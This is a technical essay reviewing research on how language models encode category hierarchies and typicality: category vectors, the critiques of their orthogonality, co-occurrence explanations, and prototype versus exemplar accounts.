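To test whether category vectors exist, Park and colleagues estimated each vector from 70 per cent of the category's words and measured the positions of the other 30 per cent along it. These held-out words averaged close to 1, while random words were close to 0. The formula forces the training words to average exactly 1, so only the held-out words provide evidence. As a baseline, they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, which made every category a random collection, and the held-out words were then close to 0. The test is somewhat easier to pass than it sounds, because "dogs" can be in the held-out set when "dog" is in the training set.

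The similarities between category vectors also roughly matched the WordNet hierarchy. Sibling categories such as mammals and birds had similar vectors, but after shuffling the vectors were nearly orthogonal. The cosine between a parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was close to 0, as Theorem 8 predicts. Results for nouns were similar in LLaMA-3-8B, a larger model from Meta.

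Finally, they calculated the effect of adding the difference between two parent category vectors, scaled to length 1, to the final activation vector. For each pair of categories, the table gives the change in the log-odds of a word from the second category against a word from the first.

| Vector added | Words compared | Mean change | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant → animal | plant, animal | 5.13 | 1.17 |
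| plant → animal | mammal, reptile | −0.06 | 1.22 |
| fluid → solid | fluid, solid | 9.83 | 1.11 |
| fluid → solid | crystal, food | 0.38 | 1.54 |
| scientist → contestant | scientist, contestant | 14.42 | 0.95 |
| scientist → contestant | athlete, player | −0.15 | 1.14 |

On average, adding an "animal rather than plant" vector favours animals over plants and has almost no effect on the choice between reptiles and mammals. This result is not fully independent of the other tests, because the table measures the same geometry. Whatever the text, the change in how much one word is favoured over another equals the dot product of the added vector with the difference between their vectors. The table also uses vectors estimated from all the words, with none held out.

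I find the standard deviations more interesting than the means.

 

The difference between a mammal and a reptile along this vector has a standard deviation of 1.22, and a difference of that size multiplies or divides the odds by about 3.4. Whitening gives the vocabulary a variance of 1 in every direction, so the difference between two random words would have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. Mammals and reptiles therefore vary along this vector nearly as much as random words do. Animals and plants are still clearly separate because the gap between their averages is so large. Animals are equally "animal" only on average, and the variation among them could reflect typicality. Park and colleagues did not test whether the words further along the vector are the more typical animals.

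### Do random categories look the same?

Satvik Golechha, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that these results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". They ran the original code on two sets of words that should not have produced the same pattern. One grouped words by emotion, such as joy and sadness, and the other used nonsense categories of about a hundred unrelated objects each. Both produced plots much like those for animals. They also replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random ones, as in an untrained model, and the right angles were still there, so they can't be something the model learned.

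Their explanation starts from the fact that random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to orthogonal. In Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors has a standard deviation of 1/√2048, or about 0.02. Whitening brings word vectors closer to orthogonal. If a model had at least as many dimensions as words, whitening could make all the word vectors exactly orthogonal, and Theorem 8 would hold for any hierarchy, even an invented one. Gemma has about 256,000 tokens, so this holds only approximately.

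High dimensionality alone does not explain cosines near 0, however. If the vectors for "bird" and "animal" were unrelated and equally long, the cosine between "animal" and the difference "bird minus animal" would be −1/√2, or about −0.71. In a revised version of their paper, Park and colleagues added a baseline that gives each category a random parent, and the resulting cosines were far from 0.

What produces the right angle in random data is that the child's words are also the parent's words. Park and colleagues give the derivation themselves, using means for simplicity. Suppose a parent category has N words, some of which make up the child category, and that all the word vectors are orthogonal with squared length D. Then

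child mean · parent mean = D/N

parent mean · parent mean = D/N

The two are equal, so the child's difference from the parent has a dot product of zero with the parent. This holds whatever the words mean, even for the "child" {dog, sandwich, running} and the "parent" {dog, sandwich, running, France, scientist, diamond}. As expected, the cosines in the shuffled baseline were close to 0, so the critics were right on this point.

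### Does the reply work?

Park and colleagues answered with a harder test. They estimated each category's vector from an independently chosen random 70 per cent of its words, so that the child's sample was no longer a subset of the parent's. The cosine fell to about −0.2 with shuffled vectors but stayed near 0, nearly a right angle, with the real ones. They concluded that the right angle reflects the semantic hierarchy and not just the overlap between word lists.

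But the same algebra predicts a cosine of about −0.2 for shuffled words. With independent samples, the average dot product of the child and parent means is still D/N, but the parent's dot product with itself rises to D/(0.7N), because a mean of fewer random vectors is longer. The child-minus-parent difference therefore points slightly away from the parent. For a child with 40 per cent of its parent's words, the cosine is about −0.21.

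The shuffled categories fail this test because the mean of a set of random words is only sampling noise, and the two samples share only part of that noise. Real animal words have a common component that averaging doesn't shrink, so the noise matters much less. The test therefore shows that members of real categories share a component, which the held-out words had already shown more directly. When members share a component and the method looks for a direction along which they all have about the same position, the right angle is nearly automatic. The average bird is then about as far along the "animal" vector as the average animal, so the difference between them has almost no component along it.

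The dispute about emotions ended less clearly. The critics had expected joy and sadness to point in opposite directions, and objected that they looked orthogonal. The original team replied that the plot did not include an estimated vector for joy. When they estimated one, its cosine with sadness was 0.22, and the cosine between sadness and "sadness minus joy" was 0.68. So the two vectors are neither opposite nor strictly orthogonal. A small positive cosine is reasonable if both vectors contain a component for "emotion", but it is a problem for anyone who hopes to make a model's output less sad by adding the joy vector.

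Given this critique, the right angle is not evidence of a learned hierarchy. The critique doesn't undermine the category vectors, though, because random categories do not give held-out words values near 1 and their siblings do not resemble each other. The attribute-only view also predicts a shared component, since birds have many attributes in common. Such a component may not even require a language model. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) reports the same parent–child pattern in vectors fitted only to word co-occurrence.

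### Longer names and earlier layers

Park and colleagues' method works only for single-token words, which excludes most named individuals, and only at the last layer, which excludes most of the model's computation. Sakata and colleagues studied intermediate layers and names of any length in five domains: places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. A typical chain runs from Lionel Messi to soccer player to athlete.

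They fitted a separate linear map from children to parents for each domain and hierarchy level. They kept only the facts that the model got right in a multiple-choice quiz, and tested the maps on held-out branches. For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested them on Asia and Africa. An entity's predicted parent is the category whose vector has the largest dot product with the entity's activations.

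The table shows their results for organisms, on examples that all four models had answered correctly. "Accuracy" is how often the method picked the right parent, and "successful swaps" is how often swapping category vectors put the new category above the old one.

| Model | Accuracy | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 90% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 53% |
| Qwen3 8B | 81% | 35% |
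| Qwen3 14B | 80% | 12% |

Category information was easy to read in all four models, but in Qwen3 14B the vectors that revealed it had little effect on the answer. Either that model's answer depends on some other part of its activations, or the method found a poorer version of the vector. Research topics showed the same gap in every model: they were read with 53 to 69 per cent accuracy, but only 12 to 19 per cent of swaps succeeded.

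The useful information occupied roughly 150 to 250 of the models' approximately 3,000 to 5,000 activation dimensions. Different domains mostly occupied different subspaces, although the arrangement of categories within them was similar. These models apparently do not represent all their categories in a single region of activation space.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the method correctly placed dolphins among the cetaceans, but at the next level it chose "fish" over "mammal". If Theorem 4 held in these layers, dolphins would have the same relation to the mammal vector as any other mammal. One error is weak evidence, but this one is what we would expect if resemblance affects the category vectors, and it fits Rodriguez and colleagues' finding that models mix membership with resemblance. The method also assigned the Chinese city of Leping to India and then to Eastern Asia, which does not contain India.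 Such contradictions are possible because each level has its own map and the method does not force the levels to agree.

### Forty-four models and the effect of averaging

The broadest measurements come from Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*. They compared 25 vision models and 19 language models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral. They represented each concept by the mean of its members' vectors, after reducing the vectors to 500 dimensions and whitening them, and took the parent–child relations from WordNet. Within a model, they found three regularities, which held at every layer:

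| Vectors compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Child and parent | 0.72 |
| Child's difference from the parent, and the parent | 0.00 |
| Two siblings' differences from the parent | −0.30 |

Shang and colleagues interpret the negative figure as siblings moving apart so that the model can distinguish them. Averaging could also explain it. If a parent's vector is close to the mean of its children's vectors, the children's deviations from it nearly cancel, so the middle figure has to be about 0 and the last about −0.33 for four children or −0.25 for five. Families of four or five would therefore produce a figure near −0.30 whatever the model had learned.

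The figure of 0.72 is different. For n children of equal length whose average cosine with each other is c, the cosine between a child and the mean is

√((1 + (n − 1)c) / n)

Unrelated children have c = 0, which gives 0.50 for four children and 0.45 for five. A value of 0.72 requires c between about 0.36 and 0.40. So averaging explains a good part of this figure too, but siblings must also resemble one another to produce the rest.

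This calculation assumes that the parent is close to the mean of its children. That is likely if the members of "mammal" include the members of "dog", but real families vary in size, and some parents may have had members that belonged to none of their children. A parent vector computed from separate images or texts would show whether this assumption holds.

Shang and colleagues ran a control that replaced the parent with a random unrelated concept, and the three figures became 0.00, −0.71 and 0.73. But any two unrelated vectors of equal length would give −0.71, and a random concept is not the mean of the children. The control therefore shows that parents are related to their children, but not that the relation is more than averaging. A better comparison would use invented families, each with the mean of its children as the parent.

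Their main result comes from comparing different models. They rotated one model's space to match another's using half of a set of 20,000 concepts, then compared pairs of concepts from the other half. For two language models, the difference between a pair of concepts, such as dog minus cat, had an average cosine of 0.91 with the same difference in the other model. The average was 0.73 for two vision models and 0.49 for a vision model and a language model. Untrained models scored close to zero.

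Averaging over a concept's members strengthens this agreement by removing much of the variation specific to each example, but it doesn't create the agreement, since the figure between language models was already 0.73 for individual captions. The concept vectors themselves agreed much less than their differences did, with a cosine of 0.36 between language models. Much of that gap probably arises because Shang and colleagues added each model's overall mean back before comparing the vectors, and this constant cancels in any difference.

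The 0.91 is good evidence that language models arrange concepts in similar ways, but weak evidence about prototypes, because the pairs were random concepts rather than members paired with their categories. The differences between concepts would match just as well if two models both stored exemplars, or both stored only attribute values, and arranged them alike.

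## Why would text statistics alone produce this geometry?

Different models may arrange concepts alike simply because they learned from similar text. Writers mention birds near other animals more often than near bridges, so any method that compresses such regularities into vectors will tend to put animals close together. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Andres Nava and Matthieu Wyart work out what this tendency implies for a whole hierarchy. The resulting geometry looks much like a category plus deviations, but their derivation doesn't require a model to use either the category or the deviations.

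### From word counts to vectors

Nava and Wyart took the nouns in English Wikipedia and counted how often each pair occurred within 16 nouns of each other, giving more weight to closer pairs. For words i and j they then calculated

M(i, j) = 2 [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] ÷ [P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

where P(i, j) is how often the two words occur together and P(i)P(j) is how often they would do so by chance. M is zero at the chance level and can't exceed 2. On average it falls quickly with distance in the WordNet hierarchy:

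M ≈ 1.967 e^(−1.235 d)

Here d is the number of steps between the words, so each extra step divides M by about 3.4. "Bird" and "animal" are one step apart (M = 0.57), "bird" and "fish" are two (0.17), and "bird" and "flower" are four (0.014). The theory doesn't account for the scatter of individual pairs around this curve.

Word2vec, a method for computing static word vectors, approximately breaks such a matrix into a sum of simpler patterns, or modes. Each mode is an eigenvector of M, which is a list φ of one number per word that M multiplies by a single factor λ, the eigenvalue. A word's coordinate on mode k is its number in φₖ times √λₖ. If the vectors have fewer dimensions than there are modes, they keep only the modes with the largest eigenvalues.

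### A tree with four leaves

Take a small tree in which organisms divide into plants and animals, plants into flowers and trees, and animals into birds and fish. With the fitted curve, the four strongest modes give the leaves these coordinates:

| Mode | Eigenvalue | Flower | Tree | Bird | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly constant | 3.47 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Plant or animal | 2.71 | 0.64 | 0.64 | −0.64 | −0.64 |
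| Flower or tree | 1.80 | 0.95 | −0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Bird or fish | 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | −0.95 |

The first mode has the same sign for every word, with somewhat larger values for the general words "organism", "plant" and "animal". The bird–fish mode assigns 1 to "bird", −1 to "fish" and 0 to every other word. Multiplying this pattern by M gives M(bird, bird) − M(bird, fish) = 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80 for "bird" and −1.80 for "fish". Every other word stays at 0, because it is equally far from "bird" and "fish" and their contributions cancel. The pattern is an eigenvector because the matrix only rescales it.

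The plant–animal mode works the same way but combines contributions from six words rather than two. These contributions reinforce one another, so its eigenvalue is larger. Nava and Wyart prove that the main splits follow this order, from coarse to fine, in any regular tree where M is positive and decreases with distance.

If we keep only the first two modes, "bird" and "fish" land on the same point, which is their average. The fourth mode then separates them:

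bird ≈ (0.53, −0.64, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 0.95)

fish ≈ (0.53, −0.64, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0, −0.95)

This geometry, a shared category vector plus a deviation at right angles to it, arises solely from how co-occurrence varies with distance. The deviation is longer than the shared vector. An eigenvalue measures a mode's strength across all words, so a mode that concerns only two words can be weak overall but still strongly affect their vectors.

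However, the idealised tree cannot represent typicality, because all its animal leaves have the same coordinate on the plant–animal mode. In a larger tree, robins and penguins would likewise be equally typical birds. If typicality also has a statistical origin, it must come from the scatter that the theory leaves out.

### How well do real vectors fit?

Nava and Wyart tested the theory on 11,735 nouns, using word2vec-style vectors made from the Wikipedia counts and the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B. They sampled up to 5,000 trees of 15 words from WordNet for each root word. They then compared the k strongest modes of the real vectors with the k strongest predicted modes. Their score is 1 if the two sets of modes span the same space, and it averages k/15 if the real modes point in random directions.

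Both kinds of vector scored well above a baseline that shuffled the vectors among the words. They also scored above a stricter baseline that only rearranged the 15 vectors within each tree. Only 21 root words had enough descendants for a 15-word tree, but 144 had enough for a seven-word tree, and most of those still scored above the stricter baseline.

The fit was much weaker inside the models. Nava and Wyart gave Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B single words such as "Cat" and took the activation vectors from the middle layer. These results may understate the fit, because a bare word is an unusual input and they didn't search for a better layer. But the theory's best results are for unembedding vectors, which are fixed for each word and so are more like static word vectors than the activations are.

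Vectors built from the fitted curve, without a language model, also reproduce the near-right angle in Park and colleagues' parent–child test. The distances between words came from WordNet, and only the curve's two parameters came from text, so the hierarchy was built into the vectors. Words below "animal" therefore share a component, which is enough to nearly guarantee the angle.

The vectors for single words behave differently. On the fitted curve, the cosine between "animal" and "bird minus animal" is

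−√[(1.967 − 0.572) / (2 × 1.967)] ≈ −0.60

which is nowhere near a right angle. The pattern belongs to category vectors estimated from many words, and not to the vector for the category's name.

### Why deleting sentences may not help

One possible test of the statistical account is to remove the sentences in which category members occur together. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) did the equivalent for months, which lie on a circle in both word vectors and language models. They deleted all co-occurrences between months from a matrix of 25,000 words and recomputed the 1,000-dimensional vectors. The months still formed a circle in the right order.

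The proposed explanation is that the season affects how often many other words appear. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse, so the months' arrangement comes from their co-occurrence with the rest of the vocabulary. A few strongly seasonal words were enough to recover this arrangement, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Words like "nest" and "feathers" probably provide similar evidence about birds. If so, a component shared by birds would depend on their co-occurrence with words across the whole vocabulary, and not mainly on sentences that list several birds.

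### Which distinctions does a network learn first?

The modes above describe finished vectors. Saxe and colleagues studied how a network acquires such modes during training. Their network is "deep" only in having two sets of weights: the first turns an item, such as a canary, into a hidden vector, and the second turns that vector into predicted features. Both sets start small. Their central equation gives the strength a that the network has learned for a mode by time t:

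a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) ÷ [e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀]

where s is the mode's strength in the data, a₀ is its small starting value and τ sets the speed of learning. It is the solution of

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The value of a grows slowly while it is small, then rises steeply, and levels off as it approaches s. If a starts at a small value ε, it comes within ε of s after a time of about (τ/s) ln(s/ε). With ε = 0.01, a mode of strength 2 takes 2.6τ and a mode of strength 1 takes 4.6τ. Broad distinctions, such as plants against animals, account for more of the data and have larger s, so the network learns them first.

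This depends on having two sets of weights. With only one, the time is τ ln(s/ε), or 5.3τ and 4.6τ for the same two modes, so the stronger mode is no longer learned first.

Unlike the idealised tree, this theory does allow for typicality. An item's position on a mode is

v(i) = (1 / Ps) Σₘ u(m) o(i, m)

where P is the number of items, o(i, m) is item i's value on feature m, and u(m) is the weight of that feature in the mode's prototype. If flying has a positive weight on the bird side of a bird–fish mode, a penguin loses that contribution and sits closer to the middle than an otherwise identical bird that flies.

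Some categories are too weak for the network to learn at all. Saxe and colleagues consider a category of Kₒ items that tend to share K_f features, hidden among Nₒ items and N_f features. The network picks it up only if

C = SNR × KₒK_f ÷ √(NₒN_f)

is greater than 1, where SNR measures how much more common the features are inside the category than outside. With SNR = 1, a category of 40 items and 40 features among 1,000 items and 1,600 features has C = 1.26, so the network learns it. With 30 of each, C is 0.71 and it doesn't. By this reasoning, "flightless birds", a small group with few distinctive features in common, might not get a mode of its own.

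In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) extend the argument to language models, which learn by predicting the next word rather than from tables of features. They replace the table of features with one recording which words can follow which contexts. They also trained a two-layer transformer, the type of network used in language models, on sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is …". It had separated animals from plants by the 20th pass through the data, and learned finer classes such as "lives in water" between the 40th and the 200th.

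Their proof of this order makes two large simplifications. It lets the vector for each context vary freely, whereas a real model must compute it from the words, and it uses squared error instead of the usual training objective. Real text is also less orderly than a tree of organisms. In samples from children's stories and Wikipedia, Zhao and Thrampoulidis found that single modes seldom had a recognisable meaning, and that it took combinations of five to seven modes to find groups such as past-tense verbs. So even if "bird" is a clear pattern in a model's vectors, it may not be a single mode.

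### Does a statistical origin mean the model doesn't use it?

Nava and Wyart conclude that the organisation of word vectors "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". This does not imply that models don't use it. Language models learn to predict text, so their function is to reproduce its statistics. The component that animal words share does affect the model's scores at the last step. It is an open question whether earlier layers also use this component, for example to compute what is true of a penguin.

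Models appear to use this kind of geometry in some tasks but not others. Karkada and colleagues point to research in which models use curved arrangements of vectors to decide where to break a line of text. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February, rather than moving six places around the circle on which its months lie.

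They established this by moving parts of the activations between prompts. When they moved the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February", and such swaps worked about as often as the unmodified model answers month questions correctly. Moving the result from a month question into an addition problem produced the expected number, or that number plus 100, more than 60 per cent of the time, and never produced a month. The model combined the inputs at layer 18, but they couldn't reliably find the circle at the position where the model gives its answer until layers 22 to 25. So a probe would find a real circle that text statistics can explain, but the model doesn't use it for this sum, though it may use it for something else.

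*Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on categories. It compares seven language models with versions trained further on images. Measured by Park and colleagues' method, the arrangement of categories was nearly the same within each pair, with correlations of 0.95 or more. Yet in six of the seven pairs, the image-trained version was better at text-only questions that required knowing, for example, that a dog in a described scene is an animal. In most pairs, the two versions did about equally well when asked directly whether one thing is a kind of another. Models can therefore have nearly identical category geometry but differ in how they use it. Small differences in geometry might still matter, because the two pairs with the largest gaps in performance also had the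 least similar geometry.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that the component controlling whether "robins" inherit a new property of "birds" had its strongest effect at the end of the second noun, around layer 10 in Mistral 7B and layers 10 to 20 in Gemma 2 9B. Their search was less successful when they replaced "yes" and "no" with the arbitrary words "chart" and "view", which suggests that it wasn't fitting just any pattern. But they did not compare this component with the modes that co-occurrence predicts.

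That comparison would test whether the model uses the geometry, separately from where the geometry comes from. An experimenter could calculate the bird and fish components from word counts alone, fit a map from the static vectors to a middle layer using words from other categories, and replace the bird component with the fish component in the activations for "penguin". The test questions should have yes-or-no answers, such as whether penguins share a made-up property of birds, so that the swap can't succeed just by raising the scores of fish words. If the swap changes the answers about as often as one using a component of the same size found by Rodriguez and colleagues' method, later layers use the statistical structure. If the answers rarely change but a probe still detects "fish" in the altered vector, the structure is present but the model isn't using it for this task.

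Training small models from scratch would allow a stronger test. The training text could state that an invented animal is a bird but otherwise mention it alongside fish, nets and rivers. The animal's vector should then lie near the vectors for fish. If the model still gives the animal new properties of birds and not of fish, the model's inferences don't depend on that position. If it gives the animal the properties of fish instead, the inferences probably do depend on position, although the experimenter would still need to move the vector and check whether the answers change to match.

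## Do models behave as if they stored prototypes or exemplars?

Language models' vectors carry some information about typicality, and either a prototype rule or an exemplar rule can sort them into human categories with about 90 per cent accuracy. Neither fact shows how the models themselves classify things, because both theories predict typicality, and a rule that a researcher applies to the vectors only describes how they are arranged. Experiments on learning come closer to testing the theories, but their results can still fit both, because an exemplar model that isn't very sensitive to individual cases behaves much like a prototype model.

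### Do the vectors reflect typicality?

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitised three classic sets of human judgements (two by Rosch, one by McCloskey and Glucksberg), which together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. They compared the judgements with vectors from more than 40 models, the largest with 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

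They first grouped the vectors with k-means, a method that divides points into a chosen number of clusters, each centred on the mean of its points. They then scored how well these clusters agreed with the human categories, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average score was about 0.45 for input embeddings and 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, a small model trained to fill in missing words, scored 0.60, which equalled or beat the scores of models a hundred times its size. The actual strength of the agreement is unclear because an appendix lists much lower scores for the input embeddings: 0.16 to 0.27 for BERT-large, depending on the dataset, and below 0.1 for most other models.

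The typicality test ranks items by the cosine between each item and its category's name, such as "robin" and "bird", and compares that order with people's ratings. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. "Best layer" means the layer whose clusters best matched the human categories.

| Vectors | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg |
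|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large, input | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| BERT-large, best layer | −0.12 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 9B, input | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B, best layer | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3 70B, input | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3 70B, best layer | −0.11 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Shani and colleagues conclude that models capture the boundaries of human categories but miss most of their internal structure. The low correlations are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the vector for a category's noun is a poor stand-in for the category's centre, as the comparison of "scientist" with the average scientist showed. The table captions describe a comparison with the centre instead, so it isn't clear which comparison produced the figures. According to the captions, higher human scores mean less typical items. Taken literally, that would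 make every positive correlation a mismatch with human judgments, so the scores were presumably reversed at some point.

The figures also seem to pool all the items in a dataset. In the 1975 data, a correlation of 0.084 counts as statistically significant and one of 0.082 does not, which matches the threshold for about 550 items. Pooling can hide a correct order within each category. Suppose a model's cosines with "bird" are 0.6 for robins and 0.5 for penguins, while its cosines with "furniture" are 0.3 for chairs and 0.2 for lamps. If people find robins and chairs equally typical, and penguins and lamps equally atypical, the model has ordered both categories correctly, but the pooled correlation is only 0.45.

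A high correlation wouldn't favour prototypes over exemplars, because Nosofsky's exemplar model also predicts that robins are more typical than penguins. Shani and colleagues say they do not try to decide between the two theories.

Their other main claim is that models compress categories more efficiently than people do. They score a set of clusters by

L = complexity + distortion

where complexity is the number of bits that an item's cluster reveals about which item it is, and distortion is the average squared distance between items and the mean of their cluster. Lower is better, and the k-means clusters scored lower than the human categories however many clusters there were. But k-means chooses its clusters to make exactly this distortion small. If Shani and colleagues scored the human categories with the same vectors, as the formula implies, those categories could never have less distortion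 than the best set of the same number of clusters. The comparison therefore says little about whether people store richer categories than models do. Nor did L predict ability: across 13 models, its correlation with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was −0.20 and not significant.

### The best example may not be the average one

Researchers usually compute the prototype view's reference point as a mean, but Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*, suggest that a model's prototype may be shifted from the average toward the ideal. They gave GPT-4 six short descriptions for each of eight categories, including dogs, salads, hospitals and high-school teachers. One described a teacher who knew the material but was boring. GPT-4 rated how average each case was, how ideal it was, and how good, paradigmatic and prototypical an example it was. The last three ratings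 agreed closely, so the researchers averaged them into a single prototype rating. In 39 of 46 cases, this rating differed from the "average" rating in the direction of the "ideal" rating.

People show a similar bias in the experiment this one copies. However, in six of the eight categories, GPT-4's mean prototype rating was higher than both its average and ideal ratings. For salads, the prototype rating was 5.44, while the other two were both 4.5. A blend of the average and the ideal should fall between them, so GPT-4 may produce part of the effect by giving higher numbers when a question contains the word "example". Rating whether something is a "good example" also partly involves rating its quality.

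A second experiment avoids these problems by inventing a hobby called "glubbing". The prompt listed the weekly hours of 100 people, drawn from a distribution with a mean of 45, and gave each person a grade. When more glubbing was healthy and earned better grades, GPT-4's answers to a request for the first number that came to mind averaged 46.7. When more glubbing was unhealthy, they averaged 36.5. Asked for the average instead, it gave answers close to the true mean in both conditions. So GPT-4 could work out the mean, but a different value came out when the question was about what came to mind. (The same paper's test with everyday quantities is much less convincing. GPT-4 often answered with a number near 3, even for the calories a person eats in a day, and a small number lands on the "ideal" side whenever less is better.)

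This matters for anyone who measures deviations from a mean. Let m be the mean of the vectors for cars and m′ the point that the model actually treats as typical, if there is one. Then

x − m = (x − m′) + (m′ − m)

The last term is the same for every car, so it doesn't affect the difference between two cars. But if m′ is skewed towards good cars, subtracting the mean makes the model's typical car look like a deviation and shifts every other car's deviation by the same amount. The prototype in Saxe and colleagues' network would cause the same problem, because it resembles a caricature more than an average.

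GPT-4's ratings do not show that m′ exists in its activations, though. An exemplar model could produce the same lean by giving admired cases more weight, for instance because people write about them more often.

### Sorting objects by each rule

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* applied both theories to the same vectors. LLaMA3-70B read definitions of everyday objects, after some examples of definitions paired with words, and the researchers took its activation vector at the point where it was about to name the object. They then sorted 962 objects into 23 human categories. The prototype rule left one object out, averaged the other members of each category and chose the nearest average. The exemplar rule chose the category K with the most support:

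support(K) = (1/|K|) Σ e^(−βd)

Here |K| is the number of stored members, d is the distance from the object to each of them, and β is the sensitivity, written c in Nosofsky's model. The researchers tried values of β from 0.000001 to 10,000 and used the best one, 100. THINGSplus is a newer set of category labels for the objects in the THINGS database.

| Category labels | Nearest prototype | Exemplars |
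|---|---|---|
| THINGSplus | 90.87% | 87.46% |
| THINGS | 92.37% | 88.63% |

On THINGSplus, the prototype rule got about 33 more objects right than the exemplar rule, even though the exemplar rule had a setting tuned for the best score. This doesn't show that the model stores prototypes, because the prototype rule also got 78 per cent right on static word vectors from FastText, where there is no running model to compare anything with a prototype.

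Which rule works better depends on the shape of the clusters. Suppose each bird's vector is a component shared by all birds plus a lot of unrelated variation. Averaging many birds' vectors removes most of that variation, so the prototype represents the shared component more accurately than any single neighbour does. If birds instead formed separate clumps, such as songbirds and seabirds, the average might lie in the empty space between them, and the exemplar rule would work better. With either shape, the model itself could use prototypes, use exemplars, or not use the clusters at all.

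The two rules are not even fully distinct. When β is very small, e^(−βd) is close to 1 − βd, so a category's support depends only on the average distance to its members. If d is 1 minus the cosine and every vector has length 1, that average is

1 − x · (mean of K)

and the object goes to the category whose mean has the largest dot product with x, which is a prototype rule. At β = 100, by contrast, a member that is 0.05 further away than another has less than 1 per cent of its influence. "Exemplar" therefore covers everything from near-prototypes to nearest neighbours, depending on one setting.

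Both rules were also used to predict human labels. To learn how the model categorises objects, a researcher would have to ask it to categorise them and see which rule better predicts its answers, especially its mistakes. Even then, the activations might not produce those answers. The researchers note that models do not necessarily use these representations when they generate ordinary text.

### Exceptions during learning

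J. David Smith and John Paul Minda (1998) used an experimental design in which prototype and exemplar theories predict different mistakes. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. Sixteen people learned to sort 14 nonsense words into two categories. Each word had six letters, and each letter had two possible values, written here as 0 and 1. Category A contained the prototype 000000, five words that differed from it in one letter, such as 100000 and 000010, and one exception, 111101. Category B was built the same way around 111111.

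The exception, 111101, shares five of its six letters with the wrong prototype, 111111. Giving some letters more weight doesn't help. For 111101 to be closer to 000000, the fifth letter would have to outweigh the other five combined, but then 000010, which also belongs to A, would be classified as B. So no rule with one prototype per category can classify both correctly.

People saw every word 40 times, with feedback. They soon sorted the prototypes and the ordinary members correctly but put the exceptions in the wrong category. They didn't improve on the exceptions for about the first three tenths of the experiment, and began to sort them correctly, on average, roughly halfway through. Smith and Minda took this as a shift from prototypes to exemplars.

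An exemplar model can produce the same shift without changing what it stores. The table shows the results of applying Medin and Schaffer's rule to the exception and to an ordinary member of A, with three values for the similarity that remains after one mismatch.

| Similarity after one mismatch | Probability of "A" for 111101 | Probability of "A" for 100000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42% | 82% |
| 0.3 | 58% | 93% |
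| 0.1 | 87% | 99% |

At a value of 0.5, the model has stored the exception but usually misclassifies it, because the many similar words in B outweigh the one perfect match. As the value falls, the perfect match counts for more. A learner that got better at telling the words apart would therefore seem to have switched from prototypes to exemplars.

MacLellan and colleagues found something similar in Cobweb, a program that sorts cases into a tree. It stores individual cases at the tips of the tree and broader summaries at the branches. One parameter sets how much evidence it takes to shift the program from its starting assumption that all feature values are equally likely. With this parameter at 2, Cobweb reproduced the human pattern, including the early period with no progress on exceptions. With values below 0.6, it got the exceptions right from the first test.

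In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) fitted prototype and exemplar models, in blocks of 56 trials, to the choices that people and two neural networks made as they learned categories. The first network was a transformer, but not a language model. They trained it on about 10,000 category-learning problems written by Claude 2, such as judging whether a food is healthy from its sodium, fat and protein, until it could learn a new category from examples without further changes to its weights. The second network was trained on hand-designed problems.

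They report that the first network reproduces the hallmarks of human category learning, including a change of strategy. But they describe people as moving from exemplars to prototypes, the reverse of Smith and Minda's account. Their order is hard to reconcile with the human results, in which people learn the exceptions last.

The problems that Claude 2 wrote also had mostly linear category boundaries, so a network trained on them is likely to start with a linear boundary, whatever it stores. A nearest-prototype rule produces the same kind of boundary, so a prototype model may fit the network's early choices mainly because of the problems rather than because the network stores prototypes.

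### Memorisers that seem to learn abstractions

Researchers can also test language models by saving copies throughout training. Jasper Jian and Christopher Manning did this with GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and compared the words the model predicted after different verbs. Its predictions for verbs like "give" and "sell" differed from those for verbs like "go" and "walk" about 50 training steps before predictions differed between verbs in the same class. In a simple table of word counts from the same text, these differences appeared in the opposite order. Jian and Manning concluded that GPT-2 learns abstractions first, which would fit a model that starts with prototypes and adds deviations later.

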